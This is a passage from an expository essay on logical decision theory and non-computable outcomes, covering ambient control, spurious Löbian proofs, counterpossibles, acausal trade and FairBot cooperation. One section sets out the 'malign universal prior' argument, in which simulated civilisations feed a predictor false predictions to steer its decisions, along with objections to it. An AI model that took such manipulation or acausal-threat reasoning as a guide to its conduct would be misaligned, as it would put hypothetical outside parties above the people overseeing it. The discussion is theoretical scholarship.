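He starts with a formal theory, such as ZFC or Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), and adds two symbols. A stands for the agent's actual action and O for the actual outcome. The axioms for A describe the agent's program, and the axioms for O can say anything that the theory can express. A moral argument now has the form

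A = x ⇒ O = y,

where x is an action the agent can perform and y describes an outcome the agent can rank. O can be a real number, an infinite set or any other mathematical structure.

The descriptions x and y need to be in a form the agent can use. "A" accurately describes the agent's action, but the agent can't carry out the instruction "do A", just as a traveller can't follow the direction "take the road you are going to take". It needs a description such as "output 2". Likewise, "O = O" is true of the outcome but gives the agent nothing to rank.

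If there are too many actions to consider one by one, the agent can look for a general formula. Suppose it may output any whole number up to a googol, and it proves that U = 100 − (A − 7)², where A is its output and U is the utility of the outcome. It can then output 7 without considering the other numbers separately. Nesov calls a function of this kind a utility function. The agent starts only with axioms that define U, which Nesov calls its preference, and most of the work of deciding is finding the utility function. Any two such functions that the agent can prove must agree on every possible action, because if they disagreed about an action, the agent could prove that the action implies a contradiction.

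A commenter gave a physical example of what this generality allows. Newton's laws are about real numbers and are not computable, but set theory can express them, and a program can derive the conservation of energy from them. Suppose an agent wants a ball to get over a hill on a frictionless track, and has to release it at rest from one of two points on the track. One point is higher than the rest of the track, and the other is lower than the hill. The program can prove that a ball released from the lower point will never get over the hill, even if no program can compute the exact shape of the track.

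Nesov concludes that ambient control can in principle apply to anything, because anything can in principle be defined by axioms. What is controlled need not be deterministic, since the agent relies only on the definition to settle what it defines. But any one language has too few definitions to cover all the real numbers, so the conclusion can hold only for things that the agent's theory can define.

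Nesov also says that some definitions are constant with respect to a given agent. If O is the largest prime below 100, the agent can prove that O = 97 whatever it does, so it has nothing to choose between. Nearly all the definitions in mathematics books are constant because they don't involve any agent's decision. Nesov's conclusion doesn't rule out control over any kind of object in advance, but it also doesn't imply that any particular agent controls much.

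### Choosing between outcomes that involve Omega

The following constructed examples show what it might mean to control a non-computable outcome. Ω (Omega) is the halting probability of some ordinary programming language, and the agent prefers larger outcomes.

| Example | Outcome if the agent outputs 1 | Outcome if it outputs 2 | What the agent can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | −Ω | Ω | 2 is better |
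| Digit | The googolth binary digit of Ω | 1/2 | The outcomes differ by exactly 1/2 |
| Average | The proportion of 1s in the first million binary digits of Ω | 0.4 | 1 is better |

In the sign example, the agent proves that A = 1 ⇒ O = −Ω and that A = 2 ⇒ O = Ω. It can also prove that Ω is greater than 0, so it outputs 2. The outcome is then Ω, which no program can compute, but as with the Busy Beaver ticket, the agent can choose without computing it.

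The example shows that an agent can control a non-computable outcome, but only in a limited sense. The outcome is Ω multiplied by either −1 or 1, and the agent's choice determines only the multiplier, which is computable. The agent would reason in the same way if we replaced Ω with any other positive number.

In the digit example, the googolth digit is either 0 or 1, so the two outcomes must differ by one half. The agent can prove this, so it knows that its choice makes a difference. But Chaitin showed that ZFC can determine only finitely many digits of Omega, and we can suppose that the googolth is not among them. An agent that reasons in ZFC then has no honest proof that either action is better, so it cannot steer toward the better outcome.

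Whether an agent can control the outcome also depends on what it wants. If the agent in the digit example only wanted the outcome to be a whole number, it could output 1 and be certain of success.

The example of the average shows that an agent may be able to control a collection of digits without being able to control any single digit. More than 40% of the first million digits of Omega must be 1s, because Omega's digits do not compress. Only about 2^971,000 strings of a million digits have 40% or fewer 1s. If Omega's digits formed one of these strings, a program could identify it by its position in a list of them, which takes about 971,000 bits. This would save 29,000 bits, far more than the program needs for its other instructions. The agent can prove that more than 40% of the digits are 1s and output 1, even if it knows only a few dozen of them.

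### The outcome was already fixed

One objection is that none of this is control, because the agent's program always had a definite output, so the outcome in the sign example was Ω all along.

Nesov replies that an outcome may be determined without the agent being able to work it out. The agent knows some facts and can infer others. It usually can't infer whether statements about its own decision are true, but it can make them true or false as it likes, and by doing so it settles whatever follows from them. The agent's deliberation also helps determine the outcome. An agent that skipped deliberating because its answer was already fixed would be a different program, and might well give a worse answer.

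This reply seems right. The objection would apply equally to every choice in a deterministic physical world, and people who believe in determinism still look before crossing the road. But the reply won't satisfy a causal theorist, who can accept all of the agent's proofs and still deny that "A = 2 ⇒ O = Ω" describes an effect of the agent's choice.

### Spurious proofs

An impossible premise implies every statement, and this causes trouble for some agents. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the standard example, the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either $5 or $10, and it gets the amount it takes. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

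Suppose the agent is built to take the $5 if it proves P. Then a proof of P would make P true, because the first half of P would describe what happened and the second half would have a false premise. This reasoning can be formalized in the agent's theory, so the theory can prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, a theory that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence, so P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5 without having believed anything false. Proofs like this are called spurious because they give no information about what the $10 is worth.

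*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), by Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, describes an agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent receives a proof from a separate program and acts on it only if it is valid. The program looks for a proof that the worse action is best, and ignores all other proofs. By Löb's theorem it finds one, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10. Nesov commented that a program like this could use proofs to get the agent to do anything.

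This can happen even if nobody designs the proof search maliciously. If the world program performs a long calculation before returning the 10, the natural proof that 10 is better may have to include the whole calculation. The spurious proof can leave it out, so it may be much shorter. An agent that considers the actions with shorter proofs first may act on the spurious one. Slepnev's original agent avoids this if all the natural proofs fit within its length limit, because it compares every outcome it has found. But the world program doesn't specify how high that limit should be.

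The same problem can arise in the digit example. Let P now be "if the agent outputs 1 the outcome is 0, and if it outputs 2 the outcome is 1/2". An agent that outputs 2 when it proves P can prove P by the same argument. It would then have proved that outputting 1 leads to 0 without learning anything about the googolth digit of Omega.

In 2011 Slepnev and Nesov found a rule that blocks spurious proofs. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the agent follows three steps:

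1. If the theory proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find an outcome that the theory proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the best outcome.

The first step is called playing chicken with the universe. If the theory proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes it, which makes the proved statement false. A theory that proves only truths therefore contains no such proof. Suppose such a theory proved that taking only box B would yield $42. It also proves, from the world program, that taking only box B yields $1,000,000. Together these imply that the agent won't take only box B, so by the first step the agent takes only box B. The theory would then have proved a falsehood, so it can't prove the $42 claim.

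The agent in this model is not computable, because to apply the rule it must know whether a proof exists, however long. Slepnev therefore gives both the agent and its universe a halting oracle. Later versions use provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs, and need neither the rule nor the oracle. The result still holds for agents that search only proofs of limited length.

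The rule doesn't help the agent choose if an action has no provable outcome. Slepnev's instructions for this case are to break down and cry because the universe is unfair. An agent that followed the three steps would have to do this in the digit example. Its oracle could be used to compute the digit, but the agent uses it only to look for proofs. One commenter suggested giving any such action a utility of 0. The agent would then output 2, since 1/2 is more than 0. But subtracting 1 from every utility, so that outputting 1 yields either −1 or 0 and outputting 2 yields −1/2, would make the agent output 1, since 0 is more than −1/2, even though the outcomes are still ranked the same way. Slepnev agreed that the suggestion would work as a program but wouldn't call it optimal. He added that actions without provable utilities often arise in games where the players' positions differ.

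Other remedies are less successful. *Embedded Agency* points out that preferring short proofs doesn't help, because spurious proofs can be short. Making the agent uncertain about its situation doesn't help either. If the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the usual argument still applies within that 95%.

Another idea is to have the agent act at random on rare occasions, so that it can never completely rule out an action. This works only if the agent can't predict when it will do so. One way to ensure this is to make the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do, much like playing chicken. Even then, the agent in Newcomb's problem can't learn from its unusual actions how the prediction depends on its decision if it and the predictor's model of it act at random independently. Slepnev noted that for them to act at random together, someone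 has to tell the agent where all its copies are, but the agent was supposed to work that out for itself.

### Provability and truth

A moral argument can be true and still lead an agent to a bad choice. Suppose a world pays 1,000 if the agent outputs 1 and 5 if it outputs 2. A commenter on *What a reduction of "could" could look like* imagined the agent consulting an adviser that assigns 99% probability to each of two statements: an output of 1 leads to a payment of 1, and an output of 2 leads to a payment of 5. The agent outputs 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, but the first is true only because the agent did not output 1, so its premise is false. We therefore cannot judge an adviser by how often its statements turn out to be true. Slepnev responded that the distinction between truth and provability seemed to be the heart of decision theory.

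Requiring a proof excludes this adviser's statement about an output of 1, at least for an agent that plays chicken. But it also excludes some facts the agent would like to know. In the digit example, if the googolth digit of Omega is in fact a 1, an output of 1 would be better, but the agent has no proof that it is better.

Logicians can describe what the agent is missing using models, which are structures where all the axioms of a theory hold. If the axioms of ZFC are consistent and leave a digit of Omega undecided, that digit is 0 in some models and 1 in others. The agent's own output is the same in every model because it results from a finite calculation. So the agent can settle A completely, but if it outputs 1 in the digit example, its axioms still don't settle O. Even if one of the two values is the real one, as most mathematicians would say, the agent cannot use that fact to choose.

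### Choosing what a phrase stands for

Perhaps the agent in the sign example changes nothing and only determines whether "the outcome" refers to Ω or −Ω. If numbers exist at all, both of these exist whatever the agent does. Similarly, someone who writes 7 on a slip of paper determines what "the number on the slip" refers to, but does not change the number 7.

One of Nesov's critics made a similar point about whether the number of his open eyes is odd or even. He agreed that this was a function of what he did, but did not want to say that he controlled it, because it was an abstraction. He would say that he controlled a lamp that lit up when the number was odd. He said that there are infinitely many abstract functions of anything we do, and that it isn't clear why we should care about them.

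Another participant answered that whether an eye is open or a lamp is lit is also fairly abstract compared with the underlying physics. Nesov answered that the purpose of a notion of control is to present the consequences of our decisions so that we can evaluate them. If someone values an abstraction, that notion has to cover it.

This explains why an agent that cares about the sign of O should output 2, but not why anyone should care about that sign. The critic seems right that the agent has done nothing to either number, since it has only made one of them the answer to a question.

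However, the objection is weaker when a definition describes a world with people in it. Suppose that a structure contains a ruler who runs the agent's program correctly and cures a billion people if the output is 2. If the agent outputs 2, no structure that fits this description leaves the people sick, because the same program, run correctly, would have to output something other than 2. There may be another structure in which the ruler's computer malfunctions and the people stay sick, but the description does not fit that structure. In the sign example, by contrast, the number that the agent rejects is just as real as the one it chooses.

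### Updateless theory and impossible suppositions

According to Nesov, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory was the first decision procedure to work out for itself which facts depend on the agent's choice. Dai left the reasoning about consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Nesov replaced this module with proofs in first-order logic, and later said that updateless decision theory was ambient control in slightly less formal language.

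Dai's theory is mainly about not discarding possibilities that the agent can still affect, while Nesov's is about how a decision determines what a fixed definition defines. But Nesov's theory can reproduce Dai's policies if the agent outputs a plan. In the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent could output the rule "leave the $1,000 if box B is full" and prove moral arguments about that rule. It would choose once, in advance, and its later actions would depend on what it sees.

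The module is harder to replace when the agent has to weigh uncertain outcomes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the agent would then need to know its expected utility conditional on its program outputting a given policy, even though the program outputs only one. The paper leaves open whether it is even meaningful to ask which laws of logic a deterministic program would break by outputting something else, or what would then happen to other programs. It finds no satisfactory theory of such "logical counterfactuals".

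Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. The standard view is that all counterpossibles are true, but some philosophers disagree. Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so couldn't be fish. On the standard view, "if whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "if whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do" are both true. This would be useless to an agent, because every action it didn't take would have every possible consequence. The standard view also fits badly with computability theory, whose textbooks cover what else we could solve if we could solve some unsolvable problem. "If a program could compute Omega, a program could solve the halting problem" looks like a substantial truth, and "if a program could compute Omega, nobody would get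 malaria" looks false.

Logicians can accommodate this difference. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, divide worlds into those that obey classical logic and those in which any sentence may be true or false regardless of the others. The classical worlds include some that are impossible for other reasons, such as one in which gold has atomic number 50. A conditional is true if its conclusion holds in every world that a "selection function" picks out for its premise. A contradiction then no longer implies everything, and Huang and Wen prove that their system is sound, complete and decidable. But the selection function is supplied as part of the model, and the logic places only a few constraints on it. These don't specify which worlds it should select for "the agent outputs 2", so an agent that used this logic would have to get that information from another source.

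Yudkowsky and Soares hope that agents can manage without a general theory. An agent following functional decision theory only has to answer limited questions, such as how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's decision function had a different output. They point out that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them, and that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But the mathematicians don't know they are supposing something impossible, and an agent asking about its own choice needs to be ignorant in the same way.

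The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that their theory leaves out how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes. He also doubts that the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood, and suggests using one that is only contingently false. This might be enough for Newcomb's problem, where we could suppose that the chooser had a different disposition. It would not help with an outcome whose definition contains the agent's code, because no contingent fact about the person or machine running the code affects what the code outputs.

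A more recent approach builds the dependences into the model. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that any claim about what would happen if an agent acted differently requires assumptions. Classical game theory assumes that the other agents' policies would stay the same. The paper instead uses an explicit probability distribution over how the agents' policies depend on one another, and shows that mutual cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma can then be an equilibrium. Nesov wanted the agent to derive these dependences from the definitions, which it can do when short enough proofs exist, but there is still no general method for the other cases.

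## Which non-computable facts a choice can reach

We have no general method for working out what depends on a decision, but we can work through particular cases. Suppose the agent is an ordinary program that always finishes and outputs either 1 or 2. The table shows whether its choice influences each of four things under each of the three kinds of decision theory.

| What the choice might influence | Causal | Evidential | Logical |
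|---|---|---|---|
| An oracle world that contains a copy of the agent | No, unless the agent might be the copy | Yes | Yes |
| The set of all halting programs | No | Yes, if the agent can be uncertain about mathematics | Yes, for some entries |
| The universal prior | No, but it may influence a device that computes the prior | Yes | Yes, though steering it is hard |
| Whether one small machine halts | No | No, once the agent allows for its own reasons | Nobody can show that it does |

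### A copy in an oracle world

Suppose the agent has an exact copy in an oracle world, and both receive the same inputs. In the agent's own world, an output of 2 saves ten people and an output of 1 saves nobody. In the oracle world, if the copy outputs 1, operators keep the two-lamp box running, and doctors use it to save a thousand people. If it outputs 2, the operators switch the box off permanently. The agent cares equally about people in both worlds.

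An evidential theorist outputs 1, because learning that the agent outputs 1 means learning that the copy does too, and saving a thousand people is better than saving ten. A logical theorist also outputs 1, because the agent and the copy run the same program, which has only one output. A causal theorist who is sure of being at home outputs 2, because nothing done at home affects the oracle world.

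But the causal theorist can't be sure it is at home, because its copy in the oracle world has the same inputs. If it gives probability c to being in the oracle world, it expects to save 1,000c people by outputting 1 and 10(1 − c) people by outputting 2. It should therefore output 1 if c is more than 1/101 (just under 1%). Causal theory can thus recommend the same act as its rivals, but only because the agent might be the copy.

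### The agent's entries in the halting set

The halting set contains every program that eventually stops. Some programs run the agent and then do something that depends on its output. In the table, q is any program that does not involve the agent.

| Program | If the agent outputs 1 | If the agent outputs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent and stop only if it outputs 1 | Stops | Runs for ever |
| Run the agent and stop only if it outputs 2 | Runs for ever | Stops |
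| Run the agent; if it outputs 1, run q, otherwise loop | Stops if q stops | Runs for ever |
| Run the agent, ignore its output, then run q | Stops if q stops | Stops if q stops |

A logical theorist says that the agent's choice settles whether the program in the top row belongs to the halting set. A causal theorist denies this, because nothing causes a mathematical set to have the members it has. For an evidential theorist, the answer depends on whether the agent can be uncertain about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that followed it strictly would have nothing to learn about the halting set or its own output. If the agent can be uncertain about both, its output is conclusive evidence about whether the program belongs to the set.

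Now suppose the agent lives in an oracle world where somebody long ago used the box to print a table of halting programs. The agent gets $1,000,000 if the table lists the program in the top row, plus $1,000 if it outputs 2. This is Newcomb's problem with the table as a perfect predictor. The causal theorist outputs 2, since the table is already printed, and gets $1,000. The other two output 1 and get $1,000,000.

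The halting set stays non-computable whatever the agent chooses. Infinitely many of its entries depend on the choice, because there is a program like the one in the third row for every q. If only one entry did, the result would be obvious, because changing that entry would turn a program that computes one version of the set into a program that computes the other.

To deal with all of them, imagine a programming language with an instruction that fetches the agent's output. Let K₁ be the set of programs that stop if this instruction returns 1, and K₂ the set of programs that stop if it returns 2. Let K be the halting set for programs that don't use the instruction. For any program p, we can write a program f₁(p) that has the number 1 wherever p fetches the agent's output, so

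p is in K₁ if and only if f₁(p) is in K.

A device that could consult K could therefore compute K₁, and could compute K₂ by the same method with 2 in place of 1. Conversely, K₁ and K₂ each contain all of K, because a program that never uses the instruction behaves the same way on both suppositions. So a device with access to any one of the three sets could compute the other two. Logicians say such sets have the same degree.

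This treatment does not cover programs that mirror the agent without using the instruction, like the student who multiplies 50 by 101 instead of adding. But Turing's proof that no program computes the halting set uses no premise about what the agent outputs, so it holds under either supposition about that output.

### The agent's share of Omega

Since every halting program adds to Omega, the agent also determines part of Omega's value. If the programs in the top two rows are each a million bits long, the first adds 1/2^1,000,000 when the agent outputs 1, and the second adds the same amount when the agent outputs 2. In a language where testing for a 1 always takes as many bits as testing for a 2, every program has a partner of the same length with all such tests reversed. The gains and losses then cancel, so Omega has the same value whichever output the agent chooses.

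In other languages the agent can steer Omega. Take any language with halting probability Ω and build a new one from it. A program that begins with 0 does whatever the rest of it would do in the old language. The single digit 1 is a complete program, which runs the agent and stops only if the agent outputs 1. Coin tosses produce this program half the time, so the new halting probability is

Ω′ = Ω/2 + 1/2 if the agent outputs 1, and Ω/2 if it outputs 2.

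Since Ω is strictly between 0 and 1, the first binary digit of Ω′ is 1 if the agent outputs 1 and 0 if it outputs 2. The agent can prove this, so it can choose the first digit of a non-computable number. The remaining digits are those of Ω.

### Agents inside the universal prior

Some of the programs that contribute to the universal prior, M(x), simulate people. The LessWrong page *Solomonoff induction* (2025) points out that these people include an exact copy of the reader, though with very low weight because a person is complex. Much shorter programs simulate whole worlds in which agents evolve. Those agents' actions determine what the programs print, and therefore the value of M(x) for some strings.

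In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that such agents could manipulate anyone who relied on the universal prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) explains the argument in detail. Suppose a predictor is about to make an important decision by applying the universal prior to a camera's readings. In another, simpler world, a civilisation has discovered its own laws of physics. It realises that a short program could simulate its world and print the state of some conspicuous place at regular intervals. The civilisation works out what the predictor's camera has recorded and displays the same sequence in that place, so the program's output matches the camera's readings. When the predictor is about to decide, the civilisation displays whatever will make the predictor do what the civilisation wants.

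This program predicts honestly and then cheats, but it doesn't need an instruction to cheat, which would make it longer and so reduce its weight. It contains only the laws and starting state of a world and a rule for reading that world's output. The world's inhabitants decide to cheat on their own.

The shortest way to predict a camera's output could be to simulate another universe. Xu compares this to a programming language in which you have to type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write most programs in this language is to put an ordinary program in quotation marks and tell the computer to run it.

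Here is an example, with program lengths in bits:

| Part of the description | Honest program | Program with the civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the civilisation's world | 0 | 112 |
| Rule for reading the output | 0 | 16 |
| The predictor's universe | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The camera within that universe | 300 | 100 |
| Total | 1,300 | 1,228 |

The 112 and 16 bits are based on Xu's rough guesses for a civilisation in Conway's Game of Life, and the other figures are invented. An honest program has to pick out the camera from every place in its universe, including the insides of stars, and from every way of turning what happens there into digits. The civilisation considers only data that somebody will use for an important decision, so it has far fewer candidates. The civilisation may display different sequences for many different predictors, and the 1,000 and 100 bits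 in its column are the bits needed to pick out the sequence meant for this predictor.

The program with the civilisation is 72 bits shorter, so it has 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, times as much weight. While both programs fit the data, the predictor relies almost entirely on the shorter one. When the civilisation cheats, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of about 1/2^72 and loses 72 bits, and one such error at the wrong moment could be enough for the civilisation's purposes. The dominance bound permits this loss, because it only guarantees that the predictor will never lose more than 1,300 bits in total relative to the honest program.

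The comparison is very sensitive to these guesses. Xu thinks the civilisation's world and reading rule might take 10 to 1,000 bytes. If they took 50 bytes, or 400 bits, the honest program would be 200 bits shorter than its rival. But the civilisation could concentrate on predictors whose universal computer gives the civilisation's world a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion predictors would qualify, so this would gain the civilisation another 20 to 30 bits.

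Dai suggested a version in which the two worlds have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. The civilisation builds a trillion physical replicas of the predictor's planet, with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial moments. If a program that points to one of the replicas is the same length as a program that points to the original, the replicas together have about a trillion times the original's weight. This advantage disappears if it takes another 40 bits to specify which replica is meant.

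### Objections to Christiano's argument

The civilisation can't observe which part of its world a program reads, or whether any program reads it. Xu replies that the civilisation can display its sequence in many likely places. The honest program also needs a complicated rule for finding the camera, so the civilisation only has to make its display easier to find than the camera.

Another objection is that civilisations with opposite aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that one simple world might have most of the weight, or that only a few civilisations might care about any given decision. If a hundred equally influential civilisations did care, each could act with 1% probability, or they could bargain.

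Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument, but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior doesn't include the assumption that its user is part of the world being predicted. Under this prior, it is therefore a surprising coincidence that the user's observations come from a robot's camera and not from inside a star, and a civilisation interested in decision makers would explain that coincidence. Wyeth thinks we should not find this surprising, since anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it.

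Wyeth still doubts that the manipulation would work. The civilisation's world must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a lot of spare computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival civilisations that they cannot fully simulate. A program that predicts an intervention must also specify when it happens. Few moments have short descriptions, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody is intervening, although this could take many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, but he no longer sees an obvious logical flaw in the argument.

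The universal prior may not be essential to the problem. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that a more general argument can replace the part that relies on this prior. A reviewer of Xu's essay similarly says the problem arises for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. If they are right, a computable reasoner could face the same problem, and we would learn little from it about non-computable objects in particular.

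The blogger nostalgebraist raises the most important objection here in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). Only a hypercomputer can use the universal prior exactly, so a predictor that does so must be in an oracle world. The civilisation is in a computable world and can't simulate the predictor, so it can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use its influence over it. It could simulate a predictor that used a computable approximation, but a practical approximation would favour programs that run quickly. The civilisation couldn't influence such an approximation, because a program that has to simulate a whole universe before it prints anything useful would get little weight.

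nostalgebraist accepts that these agents affect the universal prior but doubts that they can steer it. Commenters replied that steering doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust, and exploit this, without building a replica of the government. Approximate knowledge is enough in that case, but the civilisation would have to know in detail what one particular camera recorded in a world it cannot compute. If the history of that world is limit-computable, the civilisation could keep revising its guess about the recording until it was right, but it would never know that it was right.

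Circularity is also a problem. If the civilisation could consult the prior about its own future, it could do the opposite of what it read there. Christiano helped develop reflective oracles, which avoid such contradictions by giving random answers where necessary. One commenter argued that any message sent through such a device would probably be random noise. Another replied that if the civilisation has 2^100 possible actions and only two of them are consistent with the device's answers, the device still conveys 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could settle the question.

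### Decision theory on both sides of the prior

An evidential or logical theorist in the civilisation would say that the civilisation's choice affects the universal prior, for the same reasons as with the halting set. A causal theorist would deny this, but might still have a reason to act. If the predictor computes the prior with a device that runs every program, the device simulates the civilisation, and the simulated inhabitants cause part of the device's output. A causal theorist in the civilisation can't rule out being one of these simulated inhabitants.

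The predictor's decision theory matters too. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested that a predictor using logical decision theory could refuse to do what the civilisation wants, so the civilisation would have no reason to simulate it. Somebody else objected that the predictor needs a prior to find out what situation it is in, and that a manipulated prediction looks to it like any other belief about the world. The objection seems right when the predictor doesn't recognise the civilisation's false prediction as manipulation. Refusal is more promising against open threats and bribes, which work only if the predictor knows about them.

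Another commenter imagined a civilisation that runs so many simulations that 99.9% of the agent's copies are in them, and rewards every copy that obeys. A causal theorist who believed this would also obey, hoping to be one of the simulated copies.

### One small machine

Suppose nobody has determined whether a particular Turing machine with six states and two symbols halts. Its rules fit in fewer than 60 bits, while the agent's program takes a million.

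A small machine can still depend on the agent. The short program that runs all programs in turn also runs the agent, so its output depends on the agent's choice. But it never stops, whatever the agent does. To stop only if the agent outputs 1, it would have to identify the agent among all the other programs. A typical million-bit program has no description much shorter than itself, so 60 bits are too few to identify it.

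A small machine could still halt under some broad condition that many programs meet, including the agent. Suppose our machine is too small even for this and does not mirror the agent in any other way. A logical theorist then has no reason to think that the machine's halting depends on the agent's choice. The statement "if the agent outputs 2, the machine halts" might be true only because the agent does not output 2, but, as with the adviser described earlier, that gives the agent no reason to act.

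A causal theorist sees no influence either. An evidential theorist should agree, though the reason is less obvious. Suppose the agent is usually right about whether machines halt, and it has to announce whether this one does. An outsider who heard it announce "never halts" would have more reason to believe that the machine runs forever. If the agent hopes the machine runs forever, it might use simple evidential reasoning and make that announcement because it would be good news. But the agent already knows the considerations that make its announcements reliable. Once it takes them into account, it learns nothing more about the machine by making the announcement.

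We can't always show that a program is independent of the agent. Consider a program that runs another program, q, and, if q stops, runs the agent and stops only if the agent outputs 1. Whether this program stops depends on the agent's choice only if q stops. A general test for dependence on the agent would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such test exists. Still, a fact that would be the same whatever the agent did makes no difference to which act is best. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* similarly proposes that an agent should ignore the strings whose value it can't influence, even if they are the majority.

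### Links that no program can compute

In the cases where the agent's choice affects a non-computable fact, the fact depends on an ordinary computation that produces the agent's output. In the oracle world, the copy computes that output. The programs in the halting set run the agent, and the programs in the universal prior simulate the agent's world. The other steps between the choice and the fact need not be computable.

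If the agent has only two possible outputs, any link from output to outcome is trivially computable, because a two-row table can describe it. So suppose the agent may output any whole number n. In an oracle world, a ruler runs a copy of the agent, asks the box about program number n, and cures a disease if the red lamp lights. The link from n to the cure is non-computable, since a program that computed it for every n would solve the halting problem. The agent can still get the disease cured by choosing the number of a program that obviously loops for ever, because it knows what the link is and can prove some of its values. If it chooses a program whose behaviour it cannot work out, its choice still affects whether the ruler cures the disease, but the agent cannot foresee how.

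An agent might also have influence that it could never discover. Suppose a ruler takes a million digits of Omega, starting from the googolth, runs them as a program for some fixed time, and obeys the output. If those digits spell out the agent's program, the agent's choice determines what the ruler does. To prove that they do, the agent would have to prove what all million digits are, but its axioms can determine only finitely many digits of Omega, and we can suppose that these are not among them. Without a proof, the agent should give the match a probability of about 1/2^1,000,000, which is too small to affect any ordinary decision.

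The agent can know more if there are infinitely many rulers, each reading a different block of a million digits of Omega. Since Omega's digits are random, every possible block appears infinitely often, and the agent can prove this. It therefore knows that infinitely many rulers will obey it, even if it cannot identify any of them. But by the same proof, infinitely many rulers obey a program that always does the opposite of what the agent does.

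### Whether only the computable part changed

If the operators in the oracle world put every program to the box in turn, for ever, the copy's output determines whether that world contains a non-computable sequence of lamps. It does so by determining a single computable fact, whether the operators leave the box on, and it doesn't change the colour of any lamp that lights. A sceptic might object that the agent influenced only the computable part of each case, but the same objection would apply to much ordinary influence. Someone who turns on a radio determines whether there is music in the room without having composed any of it.

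The reply does worse with the halting set. Consider all the programs that run the agent and then, if it outputs 1, run some program q. If the agent outputs 1, a complete list of which of these programs stop would solve the halting problem, because each of them stops exactly when its q does. If the agent outputs 2, none of them stop, and the list is trivial to compute. The choice therefore makes a difference to exactly those entries for which q stops. No program can determine which entries those are for every q, so the part of the halting set that depends on the choice is itself non-computable. (The halting set as a whole keeps the same degree because it also contains all the programs that don't involve the agent.)

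The sceptic could say instead that the agent contributes only one bit, its output, and that facts about the various programs q determine the rest. This seems correct, and it limits what the agent can achieve. It can't make a program q stop if q runs for ever. But the thousand patients in the oracle world only need the operators to leave the box on, with its answers unchanged.

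## Trade with agents in non-computable worlds

The ruler who cures a disease if the agent builds a monument may do so because it likes monuments, even in worlds it will never see. If the agent cares about sick people wherever they live, both gain when the agent builds the monument and the ruler cures the disease. This would be an acausal trade, because nothing passes between their worlds.

For such a trade, each side must have reason to think the other exists. Each must also know roughly what the other wants, since a ruler who prefers music will give nothing for a monument. And each must make its action depend on the other's, because neither gains by doing its part if the other will act regardless. If the ruler would cure people whatever the agent did, for example, the agent would do better to build the hospital instead of the monument.

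Acausal traders can't watch each other and never find out who cheated, so they have to predict each other. The ruler is much better at this than the agent. It can run the agent's program or ask the two-lamp box about it, and can learn whether the agent would ever build the monument, however long the agent took to decide. The agent can't simulate the ruler, because the ruler's decisions may depend on lamps whose colours no program can work out.

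The agent only needs to know that the ruler will cure people if the agent builds, and won't otherwise. It can sometimes prove this from a short description of the ruler, without a complete simulation.

### Proof instead of simulation

Even two ordinary programs can't always predict each other by simulation, because if each runs the other, neither finishes. A program can avoid this by cooperating only with programs whose code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two such programs as a program equilibrium, meaning that each can read the other's code and replacing either one would lower its payoff. But adding a comment to one program makes the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. A ruler in an oracle world is very unlikely to have the same code as the agent, so this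 method won't help them trade.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It reads its partner's code and cooperates if and only if ordinary arithmetic proves that the partner will cooperate with it. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. Slepnev was the first to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each needs a proof about the other.

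Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates". From the two programs, arithmetic can prove that

if A is provable, then B; and if B is provable, then A.

Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B". By Löb's theorem, which also explains the spurious proofs described earlier, arithmetic then proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate without having to run each other.

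The argument holds even if the programs are written in different programming languages and use different sets of axioms. A FairBot that assumes arithmetic is inconsistent will still cooperate with one that assumes it is consistent, because the proof uses only the axioms they share.

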